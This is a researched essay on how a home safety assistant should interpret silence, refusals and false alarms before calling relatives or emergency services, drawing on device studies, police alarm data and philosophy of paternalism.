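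The wording of the question also matters. Apple's alert tells wearers that they seem to have taken a hard fall, so they know what the watch has detected and can correct it. "Are you okay?" alone would not tell them why they were being asked. In *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (2026), a design study of robotic furniture for older people's homes, participants wanted the system to announce what it would do and why, and often wanted it to ask for confirmation before it moved. A household assistant could tell the user what it heard and what it will do if they don't answer: "I heard a heavy thud in the kitchen. Are you all right? If you don't answer within a minute, I'll phone your daughter."

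### What silence and "okay" are worth

How much an answer changes the probability of danger depends on how often people who are safe would give the same answer. Suppose a thud has a 15% chance of being a serious fall. Of the people who have had a serious fall, 60% can't answer, 20% ask for help and 20% say they are okay. Of those who haven't, 90% say they are okay and 10% don't answer, perhaps because they have gone outside.

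With these invented figures, silence raises the probability of a fall from 15% to 51%, and an "okay" lowers it to about 4%. Under the costs assumed earlier for the thud in the kitchen, 51% is just enough to justify calling an ambulance, while 4% justifies only asking again a little later.

Silence is weaker evidence of a fall at night. If half of the people who haven't fallen would sleep through the question, silence raises the probability of a fall only to about 17%, which would justify phoning a relative but not sending an ambulance. Always making an emergency call after silence is therefore too simple a rule for an assistant that listens around the clock. Watches can use such a rule more safely because a hard fall or a lost pulse is already fairly specific evidence of an emergency.

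### Users who cannot answer reliably

An unconscious user is the easiest case if the assistant calls for help when it gets no answer, but a sleeping user won't answer either. Meng and colleagues did not shorten the wait when their robot detects only that a person is lying down with closed eyes, because the person may be asleep, but the robot still raises the alarm after 60 seconds. A user who naps once a day in front of the camera would trigger at least 365 check-ins a year, and each would either wake the user or end in a false alarm. The researchers suggest considering the time of day and whether the person is on a bed or sofa, and repeating the question before raising the alarm.

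An intoxicated user may answer immediately but wrongly. Someone who has taken an overdose can say that they are fine and stop breathing half an hour later, so the assistant should treat "okay" as evidence about that moment only. Google lists overdose among the possible causes of a lost pulse, and a watch that kept checking the pulse could detect the later emergency, but a speaker would have to ask again. Asking "What happened?" would also reveal more than a question that needs only a one-word answer, because a confused answer is a sign of danger. But slurred speech may be normal for a user who has had a stroke, so the assistant would need to compare the answer with how that person usually speaks.

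In a violent home, the attacker may hear the assistant's question and answer it, or force the user to answer. Recognizing the user's voice would prevent the attacker from answering in the user's place, but it can't reveal that the user is speaking under threat. A silent vibration on the user's wrist is safer than a question from a loudspeaker, though an attacker who is holding the user's arm or watching the screen may still notice it.

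An attacker may force the user to refuse help. Burglar alarms partly solve this problem with a duress code, which appears to switch off the alarm but secretly alerts the monitoring centre. An assistant could similarly treat an agreed sentence, such as one about burnt toast, as a secret call for help. The user would have to remember the sentence in a crisis and avoid saying it at other times. The sentence would be useless if the attacker knew it from setting up the assistant, and harmful if the attacker was the contact who received the alert.

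Users should therefore be able to choose different contacts for different dangers. PhoneArena reports that a June 2026 update already lets Pixel Watch users choose different contacts for a fall and a lost pulse. An assistant that detects threats could offer the same choice, so that it alerts a user's partner to a fall but only a friend to a threat. When the assistant suspects violence and can't ask the user privately, neither an "okay" nor silence should change its estimate of the danger much.

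People who have cancelled many false alarms may cancel a real one out of habit, much as doctors dismiss most drug alerts. If everyone who had fallen and could still answer said "okay" automatically, the probability of a fall after an "okay" would be about 7% in the example above, nearly twice the earlier figure. If calling had the same benefits and harms as in that example, this would be just enough to justify phoning the daughter of someone who has just said that they are fine. But calling would probably help less, because a person who can speak can ask for help later, and do more harm, because a user whose answer is ignored has good reason to switch the assistant off.

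### Warnings that need no answer

A designer could avoid habitual cancelling by giving warnings that need no response. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tested such warnings on 45 people in the United States who used chatbots for at least an hour a day. A browser extension sent each chatbot reply to a second AI model, which checked for problems such as invented facts, excessive confidence, flattery and risky health advice. A small label under the reply then showed whether the second model had found any. Most of the dangers came from the chatbot itself, so these warnings are only loosely comparable to one about a fire or a fall.

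In the first week, the extension recorded problems without showing them. In the second week it showed them, flagging 44% of replies. Afterwards, 44 of the 45 participants agreed that the extension had made them more aware of possible harms, and 42 agreed that it did not interfere too much with their normal use. But their behaviour changed little. They challenged or checked 8.7% of flagged replies when the flags were hidden and 10.8% when they were visible, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

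Some participants also began to rely on the tool. One felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged", and participants reported looking for alternative viewpoints less often, on average, in the second week. Elangovan and colleagues had no separate control group, so other differences between the weeks may explain part of the decline. More than 90% of the visible flags were for minor problems, and people would presumably react more strongly to a warning of smoke.

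Still, a user who knows about a danger may not act on it, and an assistant that only warns can't tell whether the user has acted. If the user carries on as before, they may have judged the warning wrong or may not have heard it. Asking the user a question at least gives the assistant a chance to find out.

### The argument over refusal

In a story quoted by Longreads (2026), a writer named Blum says the family began to worry in 2024 that Blum's father would fall. Blum defended the father's choice to stay at home, and a friend agreed: "When I'm old, I'd like the right to fall down." The father, now 86, lives with a monitor that records his coughs, toilet flushes and scraps of private conversation. Blum sought his consent, but the story raises doubts about whether the father can fully understand what he is agreeing to.

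The friend's remark expresses a serious position. Competent adults may climb mountains, smoke or live alone with bad knees, and others may advise against it but not forbid it. They keep this right when they grow old. They also usually know best what they would have to give up to avoid the risk.

A refusal that looks reckless may be sensible. In *Engaging Older Adults to Guide the Development of Passive Home Health Monitoring*, older people worried that if their children knew too much about their activities, they would start a conversation about moving them out of their homes. After a fall, someone with this fear may prefer to lie on the floor for an hour rather than have the assistant call their daughter. If the call would bring help for a bruised hip but lead to a move to a nursing home, the user may reasonably decide that it would do more harm than good.

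John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), the classic defence of this position, allows an exception. If someone is about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe and there is no time to warn them, a passer-by may seize them and turn them back. Mill argued that this does not really infringe their liberty, because liberty means doing what one desires, and the person "does not desire to fall into the river". But if the bridge is only risky, the passer-by should warn the person and let them decide, unless they are a child, delirious, or too agitated or absorbed to think properly.

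Joel Feinberg developed this exception into soft paternalism, the view that interference is justified when a dangerous choice is substantially involuntary, for example because the person is ignorant of the facts, drunk, confused or under threat. Brief interference is also justified to find out whether the choice is voluntary. Once it is clear that the person understands the risk and chooses it freely, the interference must stop. Hard paternalism also overrides informed, voluntary choices for the person's own good.

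Soft paternalism supports a check-in well, because a check-in is a brief interference meant to find out more. It supports escalation less well, because the effects of escalation are harder to undo. In Mill's example, a passer-by who stops a traveller from crossing an unsafe bridge can let go after explaining the danger, and the traveller loses only a minute. But an assistant that phones the user's daughter can't take back what it told her, and an ambulance crew can't undo the damage of breaking down a door. The need to establish whether a refusal is voluntary is therefore a much stronger reason to ask the user again than to phone someone else.

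Soft paternalism can also turn into hard paternalism in practice. If a designer assumes that anyone who refuses help after a fall must be confused, no refusal will ever count. To avoid this, the assistant needs evidence of confusion other than the refusal itself, such as an answer that makes no sense or a user who doesn't know where they are. Even that evidence is uncertain, since a lucid user who is angry at the assistant may refuse to tell it what day it is.

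### "Leave me alone" in the kitchen

Suppose the assistant hears the thud, asks whether the user is all right, and gets a clear "Leave me alone" in the user's usual voice. The reply shows that the user is conscious and has probably understood the question, but they may still be hurt. They may have dropped a saucepan, or they may be lying on the floor with a broken hip.

Mill's exception gives little support for calling anyone here. The traveller doesn't know about the bridge and the passer-by does, but in the kitchen the user knows what happened and the assistant has only heard a noise. There is also time for a warning, and the user shows no sign of delirium.

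Feinberg's view allows the assistant one more reply, because the user may not know that a fall can be worse than it feels at first, or that lying on the floor for a long time raises the risk of complications and death. The assistant could say, "All right. If you've fallen and can't get up, waiting could make it worse. You can say 'help' at any time and I'll phone someone." If the user refuses again or ignores the offer, the assistant should stop asking about that thud, because it has explained the risk and more questions would only wear the user down.

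The answer changes if the assistant knows something the user doesn't. If a sensor reports carbon monoxide, a gas that people can't smell and that causes confusion, the kitchen case is much closer to Mill's bridge example. A user who says "Leave me alone" may be unaware of the gas or already too poisoned to think clearly. The assistant should name the danger at once and tell the user to get out. If the user stays and sounds confused, both Mill and Feinberg would permit the assistant to call for help.

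The assistant should also check in again if it hears new evidence of danger, such as groans, a second thud or the words "I cannot get up". Under the rules of Meng and colleagues, a new fall or call of distress starts a new episode even after an "okay". Twenty minutes without footsteps is weaker evidence, because the user may be sitting at the table, but it might justify one more quiet question if footsteps normally follow within minutes.

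A user can refuse help only for risks to themselves. A pan fire in a block of flats also endangers the neighbours, who have not agreed to the risk. If a child is in the kitchen, the adult's "Leave me alone" doesn't settle whether the child needs help. In a quarrel, the person who says it may be the one making the threats. The reason to intervene in these cases is to prevent harm to others, which Mill accepted as a reason to restrict liberty, and it applies whether or not the user is competent to refuse.

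A refusal can also harm relatives, since a daughter may have to nurse a parent who lay on the floor all night. But almost every risky choice burdens people who care about the person making it. If that were enough to override a refusal, people with loving families could refuse almost nothing. The daughter can tell her parent that she is willing to help only if the alarm stays on. That is for the two of them to negotiate, and the assistant should not settle it by phoning her against her parent's wishes.

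### Settings agreed in advance

Many of these disputes would be easier to resolve if users decided beforehand how the assistant should treat a refusal. In *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI*, Khan, Ali and Huang (2026) studied how much initiative people choose to give an AI assistant. Their software monitored the screen, speech and mouse while 16 people explored public data on fatal encounters with the police. Users could let it help without asking, require it to ask first, or keep it silent unless they asked for help.

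At the end of a 90-minute session, seven participants chose to have the software help directly, four chose to have it ask first, and two chose to have it stay silent. The other three wanted different settings in different situations. For example, one wanted direct help with unfamiliar topics but wanted the software to ask first when they felt confident. Those who chose direct help did not want constant interruptions, and one would have switched to having the software ask first if it had kept "pinging" them.

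One of the two participants who chose silence wanted to ask for help themselves, but would have liked the software to step in if they were completely misreading the data. A misread chart is far less serious than a fall, and a sample of 16 is too small to show how common any preference is. But the example suggests that a single setting may not capture what people mean by "don't interrupt me". A safety assistant should ask users separately which dangers, if any, justify interrupting them.

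Khan and colleagues also separated what the software could perceive from what it could do. Of the nine participants who left the screen, microphone and mouse channels all on, four limited the software to asking or staying silent. The same distinction applies to "Leave me alone", which may mean "stop talking" or "stop listening". The assistant should assume the first unless the user indicates otherwise, because someone annoyed by a question may still want help if they faint. If the user clearly asks the assistant to stop listening, it should obey.

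Participants disagreed about whether a single reaction should affect later decisions. One wanted to be able to tell the software to speak up next time, while another objected when an earlier complaint seemed to have changed its behaviour. This suggests that in the kitchen, a refusal should end only the current check-in. If the user often refuses, the assistant can ask at a calmer moment whether to change the setting.

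An advance agreement can cover the questions that are hardest to answer in a crisis: which sounds start a check-in, how long the assistant waits, whom it tells, and whether it should accept a refusal. Draper and Sorell (2014) suggested what such an agreement might include when it is made between the users of care robots and those who introduce the robots into their homes. Some watches already have simple versions. With Google's Safety Check, a user decides in advance what silence should mean. They set a timer before an activity, and if they don't confirm that they are okay when it ends, the watch shares their location with chosen contacts.

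Leaving a default on is a weaker kind of agreement than choosing a setting. Apple automatically turns on Fall Detection for users aged 55 and over who have entered their age, and they can switch it off. This default helps people who would never have looked for the setting, but a user who leaves it on may not have made a choice. That matters little when a watch asks the user a question, but much more when an always-listening assistant can phone the user's family.

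Users may want to authorize the assistant in advance to overrule them. A person with diabetes might know that low blood sugar makes them irritable and liable to refuse sugar, and a person who drinks heavily might know that they always claim to be fine. Philosophers call this kind of authorization a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore his orders while the Sirens sang. Overruling such a user respects a choice they made when they were thinking clearly. The contract should name the state in which it applies and what counts as evidence of that state, such as a low reading from a glucose sensor. Otherwise the assistant could use the contract to dismiss any refusal.

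### Dementia

Dementia makes settings chosen in advance more useful but also harder to justify. A person with an early diagnosis can still say what they want, but later they may be unable to understand the assistant's questions. Their wishes may also change. Someone who rejected all monitoring may become frightened at night and call out for help, and someone who agreed to it may come to believe that the assistant's voice is a stranger speaking from the wall.

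Philosophers disagree about whether a person's earlier or current wishes should count. Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that the wishes a person expressed while competent should prevail, because they reflect the values by which the person shaped their life. Rebecca Dresser objected that this can sacrifice the person's present interests to values they no longer hold. They were mainly debating medical treatment and the end of life, where a mistake may be irreversible. A household assistant can often avoid choosing between the two views. It can always respond to a call for help, whatever the earlier settings were, and it can treat persistent distress at being monitored as a reason for someone to review those settings.

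Consent should therefore be ongoing. *Control Matters in Elder Care Technology* (Berridge, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) asked 825 US adults, most of them over 64, to rate five ways of controlling technology that others might use in their care. Being able to pause a device for privacy was very or extremely important to 94%. The figure was 84% for trying out a technology before deciding, 76% for occasional reminders of what it collects, and 67% for having the person who supports them ask whether they have changed their mind. About a quarter of respondents reported memory problems or had seen a doctor about their memory, and there was no clear sign that they cared less about control than the others did.

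The survey's sample was 96% white, well educated and confident with computers, and people with advanced dementia could hardly have completed it online. Respondents also stated their preferences without having to live with the consequences. A pause button protects privacy, but a user with poor memory may forget to turn the assistant back on. A pause that ends after an agreed time, with a spoken reminder, would reduce this risk.

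### Who may choose for another adult

An adult who can understand and weigh the decision should choose their own settings, even if a relative bought the assistant. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 similarly presumes that adults can make their own decisions, and an unwise choice does not by itself prove otherwise. A person can appoint an attorney for health and welfare, but the attorney may make a decision only when the person lacks the capacity to make it. Someone who can't manage their investments may still be able to refuse a microphone in the bedroom.

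Relatives are not always good judges of this ability. Berridge (2019), in *Do Older Adults and Their Children Agree About the Use of Location*, compared the views of 18 older women who received home-delivered meals with those of 10 of their adult children. The children favoured location tracking, home sensors and web cameras more than their mothers did. They also underestimated how well their mothers could understand the technology and how important it was to involve them fully in the decision. The sample is small and included no fathers, but the underestimation is worrying because a child who wants the monitoring and thinks the parent can't understand it is likely to take over the decision too soon.

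Not all relatives put safety first. *Distance caregiving using smart home technologies* is a study of adults without siblings who considered monitoring their parents from afar. Many of them thought a parent's wishes should come before other considerations, including health. One compared constant monitoring to life in a boarding school, but another saw little need for privacy between relatives. In *Dilemmas in the usage of community-based home care and smart home care*, a son who had put a camera in his mother's room felt uncomfortable watching her change clothes. So relatives who have lived with monitoring may come to share some of the older people's objections.

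*Evidence and User Considerations of Home Health Monitoring for Older Adults*, a review, found that older people overwhelmingly preferred home monitoring to a nursing home, provided that it preserved their autonomy and suited their preferences. In the survey by Berridge and colleagues, 58% were at least somewhat comfortable with the idea of their main supporter recording sound at home to detect changes in brain health. Women were less comfortable than men. People who lived alone were also less comfortable than others, though this difference was clear only before the researchers adjusted for other factors. The people who would gain most from an assistant that can call for help may therefore be among the most reluctant to have one.

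When a person can no longer decide, whoever decides for them should try to choose what that person would have wanted, even if another choice may be more reassuring to the one deciding. They can start with the least intrusive setting that deals with the risk. For a parent who falls but never wanders, a fall alarm that asks a question before alerting anyone is easier to justify than a camera that streams to the whole family. A person with dementia should still be able to pause the monitoring and refuse a check-in, and a relative who wants to remove those options should have to give a reason that would convince someone outside the family.

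## When a device calls the emergency services

An automatic call for help takes up dispatchers' and ambulance crews' time and may make other patients wait, even if the user agreed to it in advance. Always-listening assistants have barely begun to make such calls, but cars, phones, watches and burglar alarms have made them for years, and some police forces have counted how many of those calls were needed.

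### The route of an automatic call

When an iPhone detects a severe car crash, it sounds an alarm and gives its owner 20 seconds to cancel. If the owner doesn't, the phone dials 911, the American emergency number, and plays a recorded message that repeats every five seconds. According to The Colorado Sun, the message tells the dispatcher that the owner was in a severe crash and is not responding. The dispatcher can call back, then has to decide whether to send anyone.

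The European Union has required a similar system, called eCall, in new car models since 2018, according to Hackaday's *Pixel Watch 3’s Loss Of Pulse Detection* (2025). The RAC Foundation's *Two thirds of eCall activations are false alarms* (2025) describes how a serious crash in Britain, often one that inflates an airbag, makes the car dial 999 and send its location and vehicle type. The call goes either to the national 999 centre or to a private handler, who decides whether to pass it on. Up to four million cars and vans may lose the service because their systems use 2G and 3G networks that operators are switching off.

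Apple's and Google's phones can also call the emergency services directly after a crash, and their watches can after a hard fall. Most home products use a private monitoring centre instead. Amazon's Alexa can't dial 911 itself, as Reviewed's *Alexa Emergency Assist Review* explains. Subscribers who say "Alexa, call for help" reach a private agent, who can request the police, an ambulance or the fire service and pass on gate codes or medical conditions. The speaker also listens for smoke alarms and breaking glass, but when it hears them it only notifies the user's phone.

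That limit seems wise. The reviewer's bathroom speaker reported breaking glass about once a week for three or four weeks because of a television in the bedroom. At that rate, calling the police each time would have led to about 50 needless visits a year to one home.

Monitoring centres can handle many such mistakes before they reach a dispatcher. *Impact of COVID-19 Restrictions on Elderly Mobility and Emergency SOS Alarm Responses* covers 216 older people in the Czech Republic whose devices raised 4,409 alarms. Fall sensors triggered 300, and users pressed a button for the rest. More than half were accidental, and only 16.6% required the centre to intervene.

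### Why general chatbots cannot call 911

A former dispatcher writing for Police1 says general chatbots such as ChatGPT can't call or text 911, or silently alert a local dispatch centre. A chat service often has no reliable address for its user, who may be in a hotel or using software that hides their location. In the United States, the call also has to reach the right local centre. A dispatcher needs a number to call back, but a chat account may have only a throwaway email address. The former dispatcher also worries that a model could mistake song lyrics for a suicide note and send the police to someone's home.

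An assistant on a watch or home speaker avoids some of these problems, because a watch can often determine its location and a speaker's owner can register an address. But the assistant can still be wrong about the danger. The Police1 writer suggests that users could register a verified phone number, address and emergency contacts in advance, and that a chatbot could connect them to a crisis counsellor, who would decide whether to call 911.

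### What false burglar alarms cost

Burglar alarms let many cheap sensors summon the police, and nearly all the alarms that American police respond to are false. *Burglary reduction and improved police performance through private alarm response* (Blackstone, Hakim and Meehan, 2020) puts the share at 94–99%, and *False Burglar Alarms* (Sampson, 2002) puts it at 94–98%. In Seattle, monitoring companies reported about 13,000 burglar alarms to the 911 centre in 2023, and fewer than 4% led to an arrest or a crime report (Seattle Police Department, *Monitored Alarms*).

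Blackstone and colleagues estimate that a response to an alarm typically takes two officers 20 minutes and a dispatcher about 11 minutes. If 98% of alarms are false, police spend about 33 officer-hours on 49 needless trips for each justified one. In a group of California cities, eight of 16,000 responses led to an arrest. If those responses took the typical time, police spent more than 1,300 officer-hours per arrest.

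False alarms also make real ones less useful. So few alarms are real that most police forces give them low priority. Officers in Salt Lake City used to take 40 minutes on average to reach one, which gave a burglar plenty of time to leave. This is similar to alarm fatigue in hospitals, except that the slow police response is official policy.

### Cities that required verification

Some cities have adopted verified response, under which the police respond to a burglar alarm only after someone has confirmed a break-in or attempted break-in, in person or by camera. Private guards usually do the checking. Blackstone and colleagues obtained counts from eight of the 33 North American communities that had adopted the policy.

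| City | False alarms in the year before | Second year after |
|---|---|---|
| Salt Lake City | 9,439 | 803 |
| Milwaukee | 16,343 | 530 |
| Burien | 1,041 | 119 |
| Dallas | 57,307 | 31,358 (first year) |
| Breckenridge | 738 | 562 |
| Lakewood | 7,111 | 5,979 |
| Aurora | 14,311 | 13,180 |
| Broomfield | 2,508 | 2,334 |

The policy worked far better in some cities than others. In Broomfield, where the count fell by only 7%, a senior police official said the city rarely fined anyone and that officers could still respond to alarms at quiet times. Salt Lake City charged owners $50 for a first false alarm and up to $400 for later ones. A guard's visit cost about $35, so owners had good reason to send a guard first.

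Salt Lake City has the best records, but they leave some doubt about the benefits. The number of valid alarms that police attended fell from 64 in 2000 to five in 2001, according to the police department's *Verified Response*. This number should have stayed about the same if guards had reported every real break-in and the police had still logged each one as an alarm. Dispatchers may have logged confirmed break-ins as burglaries in progress, or officers may have attended fewer of them.

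Officers also reached other emergencies faster. Blackstone and colleagues report that travel time to the most urgent calls fell from about 12 minutes in 2000 to five and a half in 2002. The police department mentions an improvement of nearly one minute. The larger figure is partly due to 2000 being unusually slow, since the average in 1999 was nine minutes.

The researchers also compared Salt Lake City with a statistical model of the city built from similar cities without the policy, and they estimate that the policy was associated with 26% fewer burglaries. They do not claim that the policy caused the difference, and actual burglaries rose from 2,169 in 2000 to 2,512 in 2002 before falling back. Still, burglars do not seem to have exploited the policy for long.

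Some cities have abandoned verified response. The Dallas council voted 11–4 to repeal it in 2007, against the police chief's advice, as SecurityInfoWatch's *Dallas Repeals Verified Response Policy* (2007) reports. San Jose resumed answering unverified alarms when burglaries increased, according to SDM, an alarm-industry magazine. Neither decision shows that verification caused more crime. But people who buy an alarm may expect the police to come when it sounds, even if a guard would get there sooner.

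### Skiers, mosh pits and power buttons

After Apple introduced crash detection in 2022, iPhones and Apple Watches began to register skiers' falls as car crashes. In Colorado, Summit County's emergency services received 185 automatic calls between 13 and 22 January 2023, or more than 18 a day, according to MacRumors (2023). Pitkin County received 15 to 20 a day from its four ski areas. Trina Dummer, who ran Summit County's 911 centre, told KUNC (2023) that the calls were diverting "essential resources away from people who need it".

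Small centres have fewer people to handle false calls. Cook County, Minnesota, has about 5,200 residents and one dispatcher on duty at a time, who also looks after the jail's inmates. An official there estimated that staff had spent nearly 30 hours on false crash calls, according to FOX 29's *Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls*.

Apple adjusted the detector in iOS 16.1.2 and let users report false alarms in iOS 16.2. But iPhone in Canada's *Apple Crash Detection Sends 71 False Calls to an Emergency Dispatch* describes 71 false calls in one weekend after the first update, and Summit County's 185 calls came later. The detector could perhaps have used location to lower its estimate of danger, since a car crash on a ski slope is very unlikely. It would still have to account for skiers who fall hard and may need an ambulance.

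Similar errors occur when people move violently for fun. At the Download rock festival in England, dancers' smartwatches registered collisions in the mosh pits as accidents, and the emergency services in Leicestershire received almost 700 more calls than usual, according to blue News. Bavarian control centres report that over 90% of automatic emergency calls are false, according to Euro Security's *Automatic emergency calls keep control centres on their toes* (2025). That figure comes from the trade press and doesn't separate watches from other devices.

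A feature that doesn't detect danger can also cause accidental emergency calls. In 2021, Google introduced an Android shortcut that calls the emergency services when someone presses the power button five or more times. Manufacturers distributed the update slowly, so British police noticed the effect only in 2023. Britain's police chiefs blamed the shortcut for many accidental calls in which nobody speaks, as Jacques reports in *Android smartphone update results in record volume of 999 calls* (2023).

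Devon and Cornwall Police received 169 silent calls in 19 hours on 18 June 2023. Each takes about 20 minutes to deal with, according to The Next Web, so together they would have taken 56 hours of staff time. The shortcut probably caused only some of them. Silent calls had risen by 25%, so if the shortcut caused the whole rise, it accounted for about 34 calls and 11 hours of work.

Google said phone manufacturers were responsible for the fix, and it advised users to switch the shortcut off in the meantime. By July, Cleveland Police were directing users to an update that stopped the phone from dialling automatically (*Android phone feature leads to increase in abandoned 999 calls*, 2023).

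Automatic detection can produce a smaller share of false calls than a button. In Britain in 2024, about a third of automatic eCalls were false, compared with about three quarters of those made with the car's SOS button. Over 85% of all eCalls came from the button, so about two thirds of the total were false. An inflated airbag is strong evidence of a crash, whereas drivers press the button by mistake and car dealers press it during demonstrations. A household assistant that hears a thud has much weaker evidence than an airbag provides.

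### Gunshot detectors in Chicago

ShotSpotter, a system that detects gunfire in cities, is closer to an always-listening assistant because it also responds to sound. Its sensors pick up a bang, and software estimates where it came from based on when and from what direction the sound reached each sensor. A company employee then listens to the recording and decides whether it was a gunshot. In Chicago, if it was, a police analyst reports the alert to the city's dispatchers, who send officers.

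*The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), by the Chicago Office of Inspector General, covers all 50,176 alerts that led to a dispatch from January 2020 to May 2021, or about 97 a day. Police found evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases, which is 9.1% of all the alerts and 10.9% of the 41,830 with a recorded outcome. Only 2.1% of the alerts matched a documented police stop.

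These figures are not the detector's positive predictive value, because someone may fire a gun and drive away before officers arrive, leaving no evidence they can find. SoundThinking, the manufacturer, argues in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* that the inspector general audited police use of the system, not its accuracy, and had incomplete data. But the police still made the trips, and about nine in ten produced no documented evidence of a gun crime.

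The investigators also found evidence that frequent alerts in an area had changed how some officers perceived and treated people there. The alerts could therefore harm people who had done nothing wrong, even on days without an alert.

ShotSpotter might still help by reporting shootings that nobody else reports. The inspector general cites Carr and Doleac (2016), who found that only 12.4% of gunfire incidents in Washington led to a 911 call about shots. But they used ShotSpotter data, so any false alerts would make the share of real shootings that people report look too low. The inspector general also cites Mares and Blackburn (2020), who studied St. Louis after the city installed the sensors. Police responses to reported gunfire rose by 80%, residents' own calls about it fell by about 30%, and crime did not fall significantly. Residents may have called less because they expected the sensors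 to report gunfire for them.

### A crisp packet in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old student was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. Omnilert, an AI system that searches the school district's camera images for guns, flagged him at 7:04 p.m. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), safety staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it by 7:06. But at 7:17 the principal, who had not noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23, looking for a suspicious person with a weapon.

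The student told Griffin (2025) that officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. They found only an empty crisp packet. His grandfather told The Baltimore Banner that the student is now in therapy and avoids the benches where it happened.

Maryland's inspector general for education later investigated. According to The Baltimore Banner, fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required anyone to notify the police. The inspector general concluded that the position and angle of the student's hand had triggered the software, although the company blamed the lighting on the packet and other problems with the image. The alert went to 15 people, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened it on a phone and zoomed in on the student's hand. Zooming in can make it easy to miss the text message announcing a cancellation.

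The human check took two minutes and reached the right answer, but armed officers came anyway because the principal had received the alert before anyone checked it. The uncertainty was also lost as the alert was passed on, since the software had flagged a possible gun but the officers were responding to a report of a person with a weapon. A home assistant that alerts a daughter, a neighbour and a monitoring centre at the same moment could fail in the same way if only one of them learns that the noise came from a saucepan. It would be safer to alert one reviewer first and to make any cancellation replace the original alert on every phone that received it.

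The student is Black, and his grandfather believes racial bias played a part. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software analyses moving objects and does not consider race. But a system can ignore race and still make more mistakes about some people than others, for example if it has trouble with dark skin in poor light. To rule this out, someone would have to compare its error rates between groups.

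The district's superintendent defended the system at a press conference that week, Government Technology reports, and the district responded by retraining staff. For an assistant that can call the police, C should include the fear and humiliation of people like this student and a small chance that an officer shoots someone, as well as the officers' time, which may be the smallest part.

### How many emergency calls come from devices

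Clarke (2025), in *As smart devices change emergency calls, 911 centers must adapt*, reports a forecast that smart devices and digital assistants would trigger a third of emergency calls in 2026. Clarke, who helps run a 911 centre in Virginia, does not name the researchers who made the forecast, and an executive at a dispatch-software company contributed to the article. ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, later repeated the figure and cited only Clarke. LaValley (2025), in *Empowering 911*, cites a higher estimate by the consultancy Frost & Sullivan that connected devices would account for more than half of emergency calls by 2027.

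None of these articles gives a count of actual calls, and the official figures cover only particular places or devices. British cars and vans have made at least 350,000 eCalls since 2018, or roughly 50,000 a year. A person pressed a button to make most of these, so even this figure depends on what counts as a call from a device. Burglar alarms alone made up 10–20% of calls to American police in the research that Blackstone and colleagues cite. A forecast that a third of calls will come from devices could be nearly right without any new kind of assistant if it includes burglar alarms, but far too high if it covers only watches and voice assistants.

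### What rescue stories can and cannot show

Automatic calls save some people. Jansen, Jaspers Focks and colleagues describe a patient whose watch registered a cardiac arrest as a fall and alerted an ambulance. The patient recovered fully. The benefit should be greatest when nobody else is there to call. In 2023, a car left the road in Cardiff and nobody found it for 46 hours. Three people died and two were seriously injured. The RAC Foundation lists the crash among incidents in which eCall would probably have made a significant difference, though nobody can know whether faster help would have saved those who died.

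Clarke argues that automatic calls are worth the false alarms if they save a single life. But false alarms may also lead to deaths by delaying help for others, so the number of people saved matters. Suppose a manufacturer publishes 20 stories of customers whose watches called an ambulance in time. Those stories don't show whether the watches detected 20 of 25 such emergencies or 20 of 2,000. People who died after their watch failed to call can't tell their stories, and some of the survivors might have lived anyway because a neighbour was already phoning for help.

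To estimate the benefit, researchers would need to compare outcomes for all emergencies among people who wear the watch, including those it missed, with outcomes for similar people without one. Crashes would be a good place to begin because the police already record many of them. Researchers could compare how soon the first emergency call arrives for cars with and without eCall. Nick Reed, who wrote the RAC Foundation's report, cites an estimate that eCall could reduce road deaths by 5%, but this is a potential benefit, not a measured one. Baltimore County officials said that Omnilert had helped prevent bad outcomes, but their public statement did not describe any.

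### Ways to verify an alarm, and how long they take

Monitoring centres traditionally check a burglar alarm by phoning the building. If nobody answers, or the person who answers doesn't know the code, the centre calls the police. The call takes little time, but an unanswered one is weak evidence of a burglary because people often set their alarms when they go out. Silence after a fall alarm is better evidence of an emergency, since the user was probably at home when the assistant detected the sound of a fall.

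A second sensor can help confirm an alarm when the first one isn't enough. British police chiefs announced in 2012 that officers would respond only to confirmed alarms. A second activation showing movement inside the building could be enough to confirm one. Waiting for it delays the call only by the time an intruder takes to reach the second sensor. This should work well against alarms set off by insects, which caused 30% of alarms in one British study, because an insect on one sensor is unlikely to set off another. However, a cat walking through the house could set off both.

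A human reviewer can be almost as fast; the check in Baltimore County took two minutes. But a reviewer working from the same recording as the software may also be unable to tell a firework from a gunshot. An operator who can speak to the user through a loudspeaker has a better chance of judging correctly, because the user's answer is new evidence. Seattle's police now accept audio, video or an eyewitness account as evidence of a break-in, but not a motion sensor alert alone.

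Sending a guard takes longer, typically 6–15 minutes according to Blackstone and colleagues, but it can still get police to a real burglary sooner. In Southern California, police took about two and a half hours to respond to an unverified alarm. Guards arrived within 15 minutes on average, and if they found a burglary, the police came within another ten. This saved about two hours because a confirmed alarm no longer had to wait behind other calls.

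Police in Salt Lake City and Seattle exempt panic, robbery and duress alarms from verification, although Salt Lake City's police say 99% of these are false too. The exemption makes sense when someone's life may be at risk, because B is then much larger than for a burglary in an empty shop.

Graded priority codes extend this idea. Under AVS-01, a standard from the American trade body The Monitoring Association, operators score a burglar alarm from 0 to 4. Level 0 requires no call to the police, and level 1 means there is little or no information beyond the alarm itself. At level 2 someone is probably or certainly present, at level 3 they threaten property, and at level 4 they threaten life. Assigning a score takes almost no time, but gathering the evidence for a high one may take minutes. Police may take much longer to respond to an alarm with a low score.

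An assistant could send similar information with its own alerts. The Police1 article proposes a standard message that would give dispatchers the source, time, location, contact details and a confidence score. Dispatchers would receive it as data rather than as a call, and decide whether to send anyone. If the confidence scores were calibrated, dispatchers would also know how uncertain the alert was, which is the information that was lost in Baltimore County.

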